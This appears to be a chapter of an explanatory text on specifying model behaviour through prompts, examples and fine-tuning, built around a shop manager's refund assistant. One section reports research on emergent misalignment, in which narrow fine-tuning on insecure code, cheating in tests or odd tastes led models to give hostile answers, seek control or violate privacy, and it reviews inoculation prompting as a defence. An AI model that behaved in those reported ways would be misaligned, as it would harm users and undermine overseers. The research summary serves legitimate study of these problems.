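Two other rules also fit the archive. The model might require both an early date and a photo, or accept either one. The approved request from day 10 counts against the first rule, but the manager needs a refused request from day 40 with a photo as evidence against the second. When two yes-or-no features always agree, two of the four combinations never occur. The model could approve or refuse each of those two, so four rules fit. With three such features, six of the eight combinations never occur and 64 rules fit. With four features, 16,384 rules fit.

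This gives some support to the claim by Li and colleagues that complex behaviour takes more work to specify, at least when people specify it with examples. But the count overstates the difficulty, because most of those rules are so strange that any sensible prior gives them almost no probability. The manager can also exclude thousands of them at once by writing "ignore photos" in the prompt.

Training doesn't carry out this calculation, and it may favour whichever feature is easier to detect, as when an image classifier relies on a watermark instead of the object in the picture. Whether a photo is attached is easier to detect than how many days have passed between two dates, so the odds in practice may well be worse than even.

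### People and models with two possible tasks

Tamkin and colleagues built a test in which two features compete in the same way. Each sentence contains two features, such as the animal and the outdoor location in "The duck is in the canyon", and the correct label, X or Y, depends on only one of them. In one experiment, people and models saw an X sentence and a Y sentence that differed in both features. They then labelled a third sentence that combined the features differently.

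When the instruction did not name the relevant category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, the best that guessing can be expected to achieve. When the instruction named it, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close. Most other models did poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci, which was not trained on human feedback.

In another experiment, the instruction never revealed the category, but participants saw up to 20 sentences and learned the correct label after each one. The two features varied independently, so after five labelled sentences there was only about a 6% chance that both still fitted the labels, and an ideal learner would soon stop making mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 human participants, some of whom may have got tired, but every model fell well short of the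 ideal.

Models can get better at using examples that distinguish between possible behaviours. Fine-tuning davinci on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the six tasks made it perform as well as the best model on the other two. Fine-tuning it on similar examples in which only one feature varied made no difference.

After 20 sentences, the researchers also asked the two best models what the hidden category was. On most tasks the models struggled to name it, even though they had labelled the sentences well. If current models share this weakness, the manager would have to test whether her assistant uses the date or the photo, because she couldn't find out by asking it.

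These models are from 2022, and current ones would presumably follow the explicit instructions easily. But greater ability would not raise the 50% score when the instruction doesn't name the category, because the model isn't given the information it needs.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

The manager's usual test wouldn't reveal the problem. If she draws 299 fresh requests from the same archive, a model that uses the photo rule gets all of them right.

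D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied this situation across many kinds of model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a whole training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source.

One of their simplest examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and *D* is the number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

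$$\beta-\frac1D.$$

Forecasters can estimate only the difference between the transmission rate β and 1/*D* from early case counts, where *D* is the infectious period in days. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2. Yet the first outbreak peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 5%, so a forecaster who fits the early data perfectly could predict either peak.

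The same thing happens with large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of which classifiers would do best on the pixelated ones.

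They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings agreed with people's about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the version. Some versions therefore relied on gender much more than others, although their scores on the standard test were nearly the same.

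The closest parallel to the photos comes from genetics. Some groups of genetic variants occur together so often that a predictor can use one variant in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different variants from the same groups. The predictors did about equally well on British test data, but their results varied much more on data from non-British people. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

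In the manager's archive, a model that uses the date scores as well as one that uses the photo. She can get the right one without losing accuracy, but she has to supply something that distinguishes them. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 paper on the same subject, likewise concludes that such cases call for additional information about the task. The problem is different when the data conflict with the intended rule. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Ignoring the ink would probably have lowered its score on its developers' data, so the test favoured the wrong rule.

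More recent language models show a similar pattern. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, fine-tuned models on one task with 21 wordings of the same instruction. The resulting models scored almost equally well on that task, but their scores differed widely on a task they had learned earlier and on one they had never seen. In one set of runs with Llama-2-7b-chat, the gap between the best and worst wordings reached 156% of the original wording's score on the earlier task and 110% on the unseen one. A manager who tests a model only on refund decisions would miss such differences.

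### When narrow examples teach something broad

Both rules in the photo example concern refunds, but training examples can also fit a behaviour that goes far beyond their subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of code with security holes, then tested the models on other questions. Some answers were *misaligned*, meaning hostile or harmful in ways nobody had asked for. For example, some promoted anti-human views.

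*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the models in that study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The 6% rate is probably the better guide to how widespread the effect was, because nobody chose those questions after seeing the results.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but presented the code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model had learned to produce the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference.

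Bayes' rule suggests an explanation. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher who wants to show it to a class, so that example is little evidence of malice. If a customer asks for working code, a malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to hide a security hole in it. But an assistant that writes insecure code and is otherwise pleasant is just as likely to do so, and it isn't obvious why training didn't produce that kind of assistant instead.

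The model's prior from pretraining may partly explain why narrow bad training data causes broad misalignment. The persona study found a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that were present before fine-tuning and that bad training data from four unrelated domains had in common. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on the bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out a kind of character the model already learned in pretraining, whereas it would have to build a character who is malicious only about code from scratch.

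In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found further signs of this. A model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

The cause is still in dispute, however. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations. That difference is hard to explain if any bad data can bring out the same "evil" character.

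Harmless examples can also lead to misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model also gave some misaligned answers to other questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. None of these studies involved anything like a refund desk, but a manager who trains her assistant on two thousand curt refusals should probably check how it behaves on other subjects.

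### Changing what the same examples teach

The security-course experiment suggests a way to control what a model learns without changing the outputs in its training data. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues showed that the same training answers can teach different behaviours. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction during training, the model learned to answer questions on other subjects in Spanish and in capitals too. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt during training, the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without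 capitals.

The supervised loss explains how this could work. As described earlier, a training step pushes up each demonstrated token with a strength of 1 minus its current probability. Suppose the model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.01 by default and 0.95 when the prompt asks for Spanish. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 without the instruction and only 0.05 with it. The capitals remain just as surprising as before, so training still teaches them. (The numbers are invented, but Tan and colleagues propose the same mechanism.)

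Researchers tested this by first training a smaller model to speak Spanish when its prompt said "You are Bob" and to use capitals when it said "You are Alice". These sentences could then serve as inoculation prompts, although they mention neither habit. "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

The method also works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, cheating in tests or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. A prompt that only mentioned writing code for users didn't help.

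Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique independently. In one experiment, they trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. During training, they told the model that reviews about ambiance score higher. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the misleading data.

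Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. In four of their five cases, this measure correlated with how well the instruction later worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions had any effect on the untrained model, so the measure was no help in choosing one.

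Inoculation would probably help the manager less than one case that separates the two rules. The instruction "approve requests that come with a photo" would account for every decision in the archive, so training with it would teach the model almost nothing about the date rule. The date and the photo both predict the same single word, whereas Spanish and capitals are different parts of an answer, so training can suppress one and keep the other. The ambiance rule gave only a range of scores, so the model still had to use the review to choose between a 3 and a 4.

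The method has other limits. Somebody has to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave" was much less effective. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more likely to misbehave when asked to. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the security of its code could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model.

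*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes studies in which inoculation gave only partial protection during reinforcement learning, and sentences that resembled the training instruction triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. Another study it describes attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt and then removing it. That can't be the whole explanation, because both 2025 groups found that unrelated prompts worked much less well.

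*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the set of prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour by mixing in examples of good behaviour. Some of these examples have neutral or unrelated prompts, and others have prompts that reject the bad instruction or ask for the opposite. In effect, they are separating cases that show the model which prompts should not trigger the unwanted behaviour.

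### Whether common sense is enough

Better models could make much of this unnecessary. A model trained on thousands of refund policies should assign a much higher probability to a time limit than to a rule about photos. If its prior favours the date rule by 99 to 1, it will still give that rule, the correct one, a 99% probability after seeing the manager's archive, even though no case in the archive separates the two rules. A strong prior can replace a lot of specification when most people would want the task done the same way.

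But suppose another shop does decide by the photo, because its supplier pays only for faults it can see. The same model would assign 99% probability to the wrong rule. With the error rates used earlier, one separating case multiplies the odds of the photo rule by 49, which raises its probability to only about 33%, and a second raises it to 96%. A strong prior therefore reduces the work of specifying an ordinary policy but increases it for an unusual one.

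The owner of the unusual shop may also not notice that anything is wrong. Tamkin and colleagues describe an employee who asks text-davinci-002 to write commands that create storage for colleagues on Amazon's cloud service. Both of the employee's examples happen to pair a Japanese name with a data centre in Japan. For new colleagues, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes chose another, and it switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Either choice could be what the company wanted, and people might not check the location in a long command. After one more example with a name of a given origin, the model was almost always right for other names of that origin.

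People make such guesses too. In the sentence-labelling test, participants scored 100% on the negation task even when the instruction did not name the category, apparently because words like "not" stand out. They were right to assume that the label depended on negation in that task, but the same assumption would have given the wrong answer whenever the label depended on whether the sentence named a particular person.

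In emergent misalignment, common sense may even work against the designer. Someone who saw a programmer slip security holes into customers' code would expect that programmer to behave badly elsewhere too. If the model makes a similar inference, a better grasp of human character wouldn't necessarily prevent the misalignment.

A model that found both refund rules plausible could ask the manager which one she meant, but a model that is already 99% sure of one has little reason to ask. Her separating cases should therefore cover the points where her shop differs from most others, since a model with good general knowledge is most likely to get those wrong.

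## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same information

The shop's manager could put her two thousand old decisions and page of policy in a prompt, or train a model on them. To find out which works better, she would have to give the same model the same information both ways and test both versions on the same requests. She would also have to measure how much computing and how much of her own time each method takes, because the comparison means little if one uses far more of either.

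Few published comparisons meet these conditions. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier comparisons in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* and found that several favouring fine-tuning had used different model sizes or unequal numbers of examples. Some favouring prompts had fine-tuned for a single pass over the data, which is often too little. It is also hard to equalise computing, since fine-tuning uses most of it during training and a long prompt adds some to every call.

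### How many examples a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, tried to express the value of a prompt as a number of training examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million weights, in two ways. In one, they added a new output layer, which starts with random weights and has to learn what each output means from the examples alone. In the other, they wrote the task into the input. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, they added a few linking words and a blank, and trained the model to fill the blank with "yes" or "no".

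They trained both versions on 10 examples, then 15, then 20, and so on up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size. This gives each version a curve of accuracy against the number of examples. For an accuracy *a* that both versions reach, let *n*<sub>H</sub>(*a*) be the number of examples the version with the new layer needs, and *n*<sub>P</sub>(*a*) the number the prompted version needs. The prompt's worth is the average gap over the range of accuracies that both reach:

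$$\frac{1}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\int_{a_{\min}}^{a_{\max}}\big(n_H(a)-n_P(a)\big)\,da.$$

Suppose the version with the new layer needs 500 examples to reach 70% and 900 to reach 80%, while the prompted version needs 200 and 400. The gap is 300 examples at 70% and 500 at 80%. If the gap grows steadily between those points, it averages 400, so the prompt is worth 400 examples.

The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large collection of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It was worth about 750 on yes-or-no reading questions and 280 on RTE, a smaller collection of the same kind. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompted version needed about 420 more examples than the unprompted one. Some of the estimates are very rough, such as 384 plus or minus 378 for one reading task.

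At a minute per label, 280 examples would take the manager nearly five hours, so a sentence that replaces them saves her most of that time. Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned both versions, so their results show that if she is going to fine-tune anyway, she should usually describe the task in the input as well. They did not measure how many labels a prompt can replace when the weights never change.

A prompt's benefit doesn't always depend on the meaning of its answer words. Replacing words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names left the prompt with almost all of its advantage on MNLI. With enough data, the model could learn what the names stood for and still benefit from the rest of the wording. On a task with only 250 examples, the names removed most of the benefit.

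### The same sixteen examples

Comparisons between fine-tuned models and prompted models with fixed weights had a different problem, a mismatch in model size. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most of them used a very large model such as GPT-3 for prompting and one about 500 times smaller for fine-tuning. Researchers had concluded from such comparisons that prompted models cope better with unusual inputs.

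Mosbach and colleagues instead used the same models for prompting and fine-tuning, seven versions of Meta's OPT with between 125 million and 30 billion weights. They gave each model 16 examples, either in its prompt or as training data, then tested it on ordinary questions and trick questions. A model would get a trick question wrong if, for example, it had learned to say "yes" whenever two sentences contain the same words, and so concluded from "the manager paid the clerk" that the clerk paid the manager.

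Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on ordinary questions, and fine-tuned models often did better on the trick questions. But in the main comparison, the researchers chose the version from each training run that did best on the trick questions, which a developer can't do without knowing what kind of questions to expect. When they chose by performance on ordinary questions instead, fine-tuning still led by 8 to 12 percentage points in the models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights. At 30 billion, the two methods were within two points of each other.

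Mosbach and colleagues also found that 50 trick questions were enough to identify which versions from a training run would do well on the whole set. The manager could therefore set aside 50 unusual requests and use them to choose between versions of her model, if she has some idea of what such requests look like.

The limit of 16 examples kept fine-tuning from performing as well as it could. Larger fine-tuned models kept improving on the trick questions as the researchers added data. A training set can be any size, but OPT can process only 2,048 tokens, and 32 examples from one of the datasets exceed that. Current models accept far longer prompts, so prompt length is much less of a constraint than it was in 2023.

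### Facts that the model has to turn around

A model may do well on familiar kinds of question because of its pretraining, regardless of what the 16 examples add. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* avoids this problem by using invented facts. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, then asked questions that the documents answer only indirectly.

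One dataset describes fictional celebrities. It might introduce Daphne Barrington as the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*, always with her name before the description. The test gives the description and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to her name and to three wrong names. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost never right after plain fine-tuning.

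Guessing would have given 25%, so the fine-tuned model had learned something that lowered its accuracy. The training data also included other celebrities whose names did sometimes come after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the description.

The supervised loss may explain this. Training on a sentence that starts with the name rewards the model for producing the description after the name, but not for producing the name after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use both halves in either order. If the manager trains her assistant on "Norvik makes the X200 kettle", the assistant might answer a question about what Norvik makes but fail when a customer asks who made her X200.

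The gap was smaller on other tests. One used a hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked about them in reverse. Another used 69 syllogisms. For example, from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on the syllogisms, possibly because some follow a simple pattern of words, but the prompt did much better.

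The largest test had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. Prompting did only moderately better than fine-tuning, even though the researchers included just an eighth of the articles because the model did worse with longer prompts. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other sentences in the articles pointed to the same answer. Both methods did poorly on categories about which the articles gave only one fact.

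The researchers then used the prompt to improve the training data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the full dataset and asked it to write out what followed from each document. Adding these inferences to the training data raised accuracy to about the level of the prompt on the celebrity test and above it on many of the other tests.

The comparison uses the same model and the same human effort for both versions, and the person supplies no extra facts for the improved one. The improved version does take more computing, because a model has to write out the inferences. The comparison also covers only one model, although the researchers note that others had found the same trouble with reversed facts in several models. The manager can make the same repair with little effort. Before she trains an assistant on the returns handbook, she can have a model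 write out what each page implies for particular products and customers.

### Patterns that the model has to pick up

Ghosh and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on a task that involved no facts. They made up languages whose "sentences" are strings of symbols, such as digits, built by fixed rules. One rule, for example, expands a symbol into either "9 8 7" or "8 7". They gave eighteen open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, up to 1,024 correct strings, either as training data or in the prompt, with no instructions.

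To compare prompting with fine-tuning, the researchers measured how reliably a model gives correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single edit that breaks the rules. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The probability of correct strings alone would not be comparable between the two methods, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, a prompt changes the text before the string, and each affects that probability differently.

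Every fine-tuned model eventually scored above 0.99, usually with 512 or fewer training strings. With 32 strings in the prompt, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Given the same number of strings, most models scored higher with fine-tuning than with prompting, and the gap widened as the number increased. Only a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scored nearly as well with prompting.

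On languages with changed rules, however, fine-tuning and prompting did equally well, and both coped only with the language closest to the original. The prompted models were more sensitive to which symbols a language used. They did worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining, even when the rules were the same.

The two sets of experiments can both be right, because they test different things. The celebrity test requires the model to use a fact in a way that the data never showed, while the string test requires it to learn a pattern from many examples and recognise new ones. The manager's handbook is like the celebrity test, since a customer may ask about any fact from any direction. Her archive of decisions is closer to the string test, as long as customers keep sending the same kinds of request.

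### Agents that learn as they work

An agent can produce its own examples. As a refund agent handles requests, it builds up a record of what it tried and how each attempt turned out. A developer can put that record in the agent's context or use it to update the agent's weights.

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Harrington, Saxena and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B three unrelated tasks in a row: tool use, financial questions and biology questions. The prompt optimiser GEPA raised the model's financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after GEPA moved on to biology. With a form of fine-tuning that also trains the model to imitate its previous version, all three scores ended at or above where they started.

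Prompting need not cause this much forgetting. The optimiser rewrote a single prompt, but a developer could have saved the financial prompt and reused it for financial questions. Forgetting is a more serious problem when old and new information belong to the same task. The researchers also tested the methods on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The model learned the changed facts best with GEPA, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The fine-tuning method that had done well on the three tasks lowered that score even more, from about 0.30 to 0.15. The reinforcement-learning method GRPO was the only weight update that improved results on the changed facts without worsening them on the others.

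The same paper also tests agents that carry out chains of actions in a web app, but this isn't a fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning because the models and the information both differed. On three-step chains, written notes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32% to 47%, while fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0% to 40%.

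*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared updating an agent's weights with rewriting its harness (the prompts and code around the model). Which worked better depended on what was going wrong. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the two methods reached about the same accuracy, but rewriting the harness needed only 6% as many rollouts. The main problem on these questions was that the agent often failed to find the right document, and better code for handling its search queries raised the share of runs that found one from 27% to 61%.

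On competition maths, accuracy reached only 0.4% after rewriting the harness, compared with 15.4% after training. The model, which had only 2 billion weights, usually kept writing until it hit the length limit without giving an answer. New instructions and limits on its turns didn't stop this, but training did.

Alternating short periods of training and rewriting worked best, scoring 24.8% on the maths problems. Doing all the training before any rewriting scored only 15.6%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a long period of training adapts the model too closely to a harness that is about to change. Their figures are somewhat inflated because they report the highest score each method reached on the test questions at any point. Their count of rollouts also leaves out the computing used to write new versions of the harness.

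*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California San Diego and Apple, reports the fairest of the agent comparisons. The researchers used one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them. It then learned only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. The best version with fixed weights kept successful attempts in its context until they filled the available space.

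| Success rate (%) | No adaptation | GRPO | Experience in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in a code library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measuring substances in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Putting experience in the context added about 21 points, while GRPO alone added about 8. Adding GRPO to the best context method gained only another 2.2 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the two averages, and made the agent worse at managing files. GRPO helped more when the context was less selective and could also include failed attempts, adding 6.3 points on average and improving results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

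Three of the environments had only 21 or 22 tasks, so GRPO had little to learn from. In the database environment, which had 44, GRPO alone did about as well as experience in context. Mirtaheri and colleagues accept that longer sequences of tasks might change how the two methods compare. They also mention another group's experiment on following instructions under adversarial conditions, in which weight updates beat context.

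### Why the agents stopped checking

Experience in context made the agents faster, partly because they no longer had to learn how each environment worked. When managing files, for instance, they soon hardly ever looked up the apps' documentation, which made sense because it was the same for every task.

They also stopped looking at things that were different in every task. On the last database task of one sequence, all 16 attempts by the unadapted agent ran a trial query before submitting an answer. None of the 16 attempts with experience in context did. (In this case it made no difference. Every attempt failed, apparently because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task never mentioned, and no trial query could have revealed that.)

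Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the agent skips checks the new task needs because its context contains attempts that succeeded without looking up familiar information. A refund agent with a hundred old cases in its context might similarly stop opening the courier's log, because in most of those cases the delivery date was already in the customer's message.

GRPO can correct this through the advantage it gives each attempt, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average:

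$$A_i=r_i-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_j.$$

If 10 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets an advantage of 0.375 and each failure gets −0.625. If the attempts that checked their work succeeded more often, training makes checking more likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

One task was to read a $119 electricity bill, split it equally between the payer and three roommates, and request each roommate's share. In one attempt, the agent with only experience in context requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted its work. In another, the agent that had also been trained with GRPO worked out the correct $29.75, read the three requests back, and then submitted. Over 16 attempts each, the first agent succeeded 10 times and the trained agent succeeded every time. The trained agent inspected the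 result after its last change in 44% of attempts, compared with 6% for the first agent.

The same thing happened in the other environments. With GRPO, the agents went back to running trial queries, more often repeated a test after editing code, and more often looked at a substance while heating it. They still made few of the lookups that experience had made unnecessary. SDPO, a method that trains the agent to imitate how it behaves when it has seen a successful attempt or feedback, did not consistently have this effect. The researchers hypothesize that a model that has already seen the answer also skips the checks, and that the agent learns to skip them by imitating it.

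These observations don't prove that the checks caused the higher success rates, as Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge. Testing that would require forcing some agents to check and preventing others from checking. GRPO also needs a reward for every attempt, which in these experiments came from automatic graders. The manager would need to build such a grader for her refund decisions.

### What a long prompt costs to run

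The comparisons so far mostly leave out the price of each call, which can decide the matter for a business. Suppose the assistant handles *n* requests a day, training would remove *L* tokens from each prompt, and each token costs *p*. Training costs *F* once, and the fine-tuned model costs an extra *h* per day to serve. The manager gets her money back after

$$\frac{F}{nLp-h}$$

days, or never if *h* is at least as large as the saving.

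The table uses assumed figures, not quoted prices: 1,000 requests a day, $1 per million input tokens, a training cost of $200 and no extra serving cost. Providers often charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text (*caching*), so the last column assumes the repeated text costs a tenth of the full price.

| Text that training replaces | Saving per day | Break-even at full price | Break-even with caching |
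|---|---|---|---|
| A policy of 600 tokens | $0.60 | 333 days | About 9 years |
| 200 old cases, 20,000 tokens | $20 | 10 days | 100 days |

Training a model to avoid sending a one-page policy is hardly worth the cost. If the return period changes within eleven months, the manager has to pay for training again before she has recovered the cost of the first round. Training looks much better when it replaces sending 200 old cases. But if the fine-tuned model costs an extra $5 a day to serve, training takes 13 days instead of 10 to recover its cost when the prompt is billed at full price, and never recovers it when the prompt is cached.

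She may also be able to shorten the prompt by including only the five old cases most similar to each new request. If five are enough, they cost $0.50 a day at 100 tokens each, so training to replace them would take 400 days to pay for itself.

Long contexts are more expensive with agents, because the model processes the context again at every turn. Twenty turns with 20,000 tokens of old cases total 400,000 tokens, or $0.40 per task without caching. In the experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, including experience in the context also shortened the attempts, which would offset part of this cost.

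Even so, $200 is not much compared with the manager's time. Labelling the 473 test requests from the earlier estimate takes her almost eight hours, so when the prompt is short, the difference in running costs is unlikely to decide the choice between prompting and fine-tuning.

### Results that may not hold for larger models

The models in these comparisons are all small or old by current standards. That matters most for prompts, because models vary so much in how well they learn from context. In the tests by Mosbach and colleagues, fine-tuning's lead had disappeared in models with 30 billion weights.

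With prompting alone, a large current model might well match the fine-tuned models on Ghosh and colleagues' test. The fine-tuned models already scored above 0.99 and had almost no room to improve, while the prompted ones had plenty. Ghosh and colleagues instead expect fine-tuning to keep its advantage, because it should also improve with model size. Harness search probably failed on maths because the model was small too, since a stronger model would usually finish its answers.

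The effect of greater ability on the reversed facts and the skipped checks is harder to predict. A more capable model wouldn't obviously overcome a training loss that rewards only one word order. A larger agent might get better at identifying when a check is needed, or it might rely even more on its past successes.

The most consistent finding is that prompting and fine-tuning work well together. In most of Le Scao and Rush's tasks, fine-tuning needed fewer examples when the input included a description. Inferences that a model drew in context improved Gemini's training data, and Kim et al. and Mirtaheri et al. each got their best agents by combining the two methods. The training method still matters, since adding SDPO to experience in context lowered the average about as often as it raised it.

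None of these studies timed the people involved. Le Scao and Rush came closest by expressing a prompt's benefit as a number of labels, but they didn't record how long the prompt took to write. The experiments therefore show a good deal about what a model does with a given specification, but very little about which specification the manager could produce in an afternoon.

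## What happens when a prompt must carry many requirements

The manager could write a prompt with three refund rules in an afternoon, but a year of odd cases might bring it to forty. Each rule is a *requirement*, a checkable condition that an output should meet. The task becomes more complex as the list grows and as more of the requirements are conditional, such as a rule about gift cards that matters in one request out of two thousand. Requirements can also interact. If a customer wants to return a £300 lamp after 45 days, the assistant should, under the manager's first prompt, both refuse because the request is late and escalate because the lamp costs more than £200. Forty rules form 780 pairs, and she is unlikely to have thought about more than a few of them.

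Leaving a requirement out of a prompt makes the task ambiguous, and the model may guess wrongly. Including it may not help, because the model may overlook it, or follow it and overlook another one.

### Requirements left out of the prompt

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured both risks. They picked three jobs a company might give to a model: explaining code, advising on trips and writing product descriptions. For each job they collected 20 requirements from published prompts, a model's suggestions about what could go wrong, and mistakes smaller models made. They kept a requirement if at least one of three people considered it important. One requirement for the trip adviser was to warn about the weather.

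Each test prompt stated ten of a job's 20 requirements and omitted the rest. The researchers rotated the list so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They checked the outputs against all 20, using short programs or a language model whose judgments matched people's 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements. Across all requirements, omitting one from the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

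The refund assistant will therefore probably format its replies sensibly without being told, but it will probably miss the rule about gift cards. People who write prompts don't seem to know which requirements they can omit, since the models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts even when the test prompt didn't mention them.

A model that meets an unstated requirement can stop meeting it when the prompt or the model version changes. Yang and colleagues found that the rate at which models met requirements varied between prompts more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. They also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. From one version to another, the rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For instance, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy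 to skim between its May and August 2024 versions. Someone who relied on it to do so without being asked could have received worse output from the same prompt.

### Requirements that crowd each other out

Stating every requirement in a prompt can lower the share that models meet. When a prompt contained one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met an average of 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%.

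More than a third of the requirements lost over five points, and some were almost never met. GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by about 81 points. Some requirements conflicted with others, as when a product description had to be easy to skim and also follow other formatting rules, but many of those that lost points had no obvious conflict with anything else in the prompt.

An average of 85% may sound tolerable, but the manager needs all the requirements that apply to a reply to hold at once. If each of *k* requirements holds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the probability that they all hold is

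$$p^k.$$

If a prompt has twenty requirements and each holds in 98% of replies, all twenty hold together in about 67% of replies. If each holds in 95%, that falls to about 36%. With nineteen requirements at 85% each, all of them hold in less than 5% of replies. For all twenty to hold in 95% of replies, each must hold in about 99.7%.

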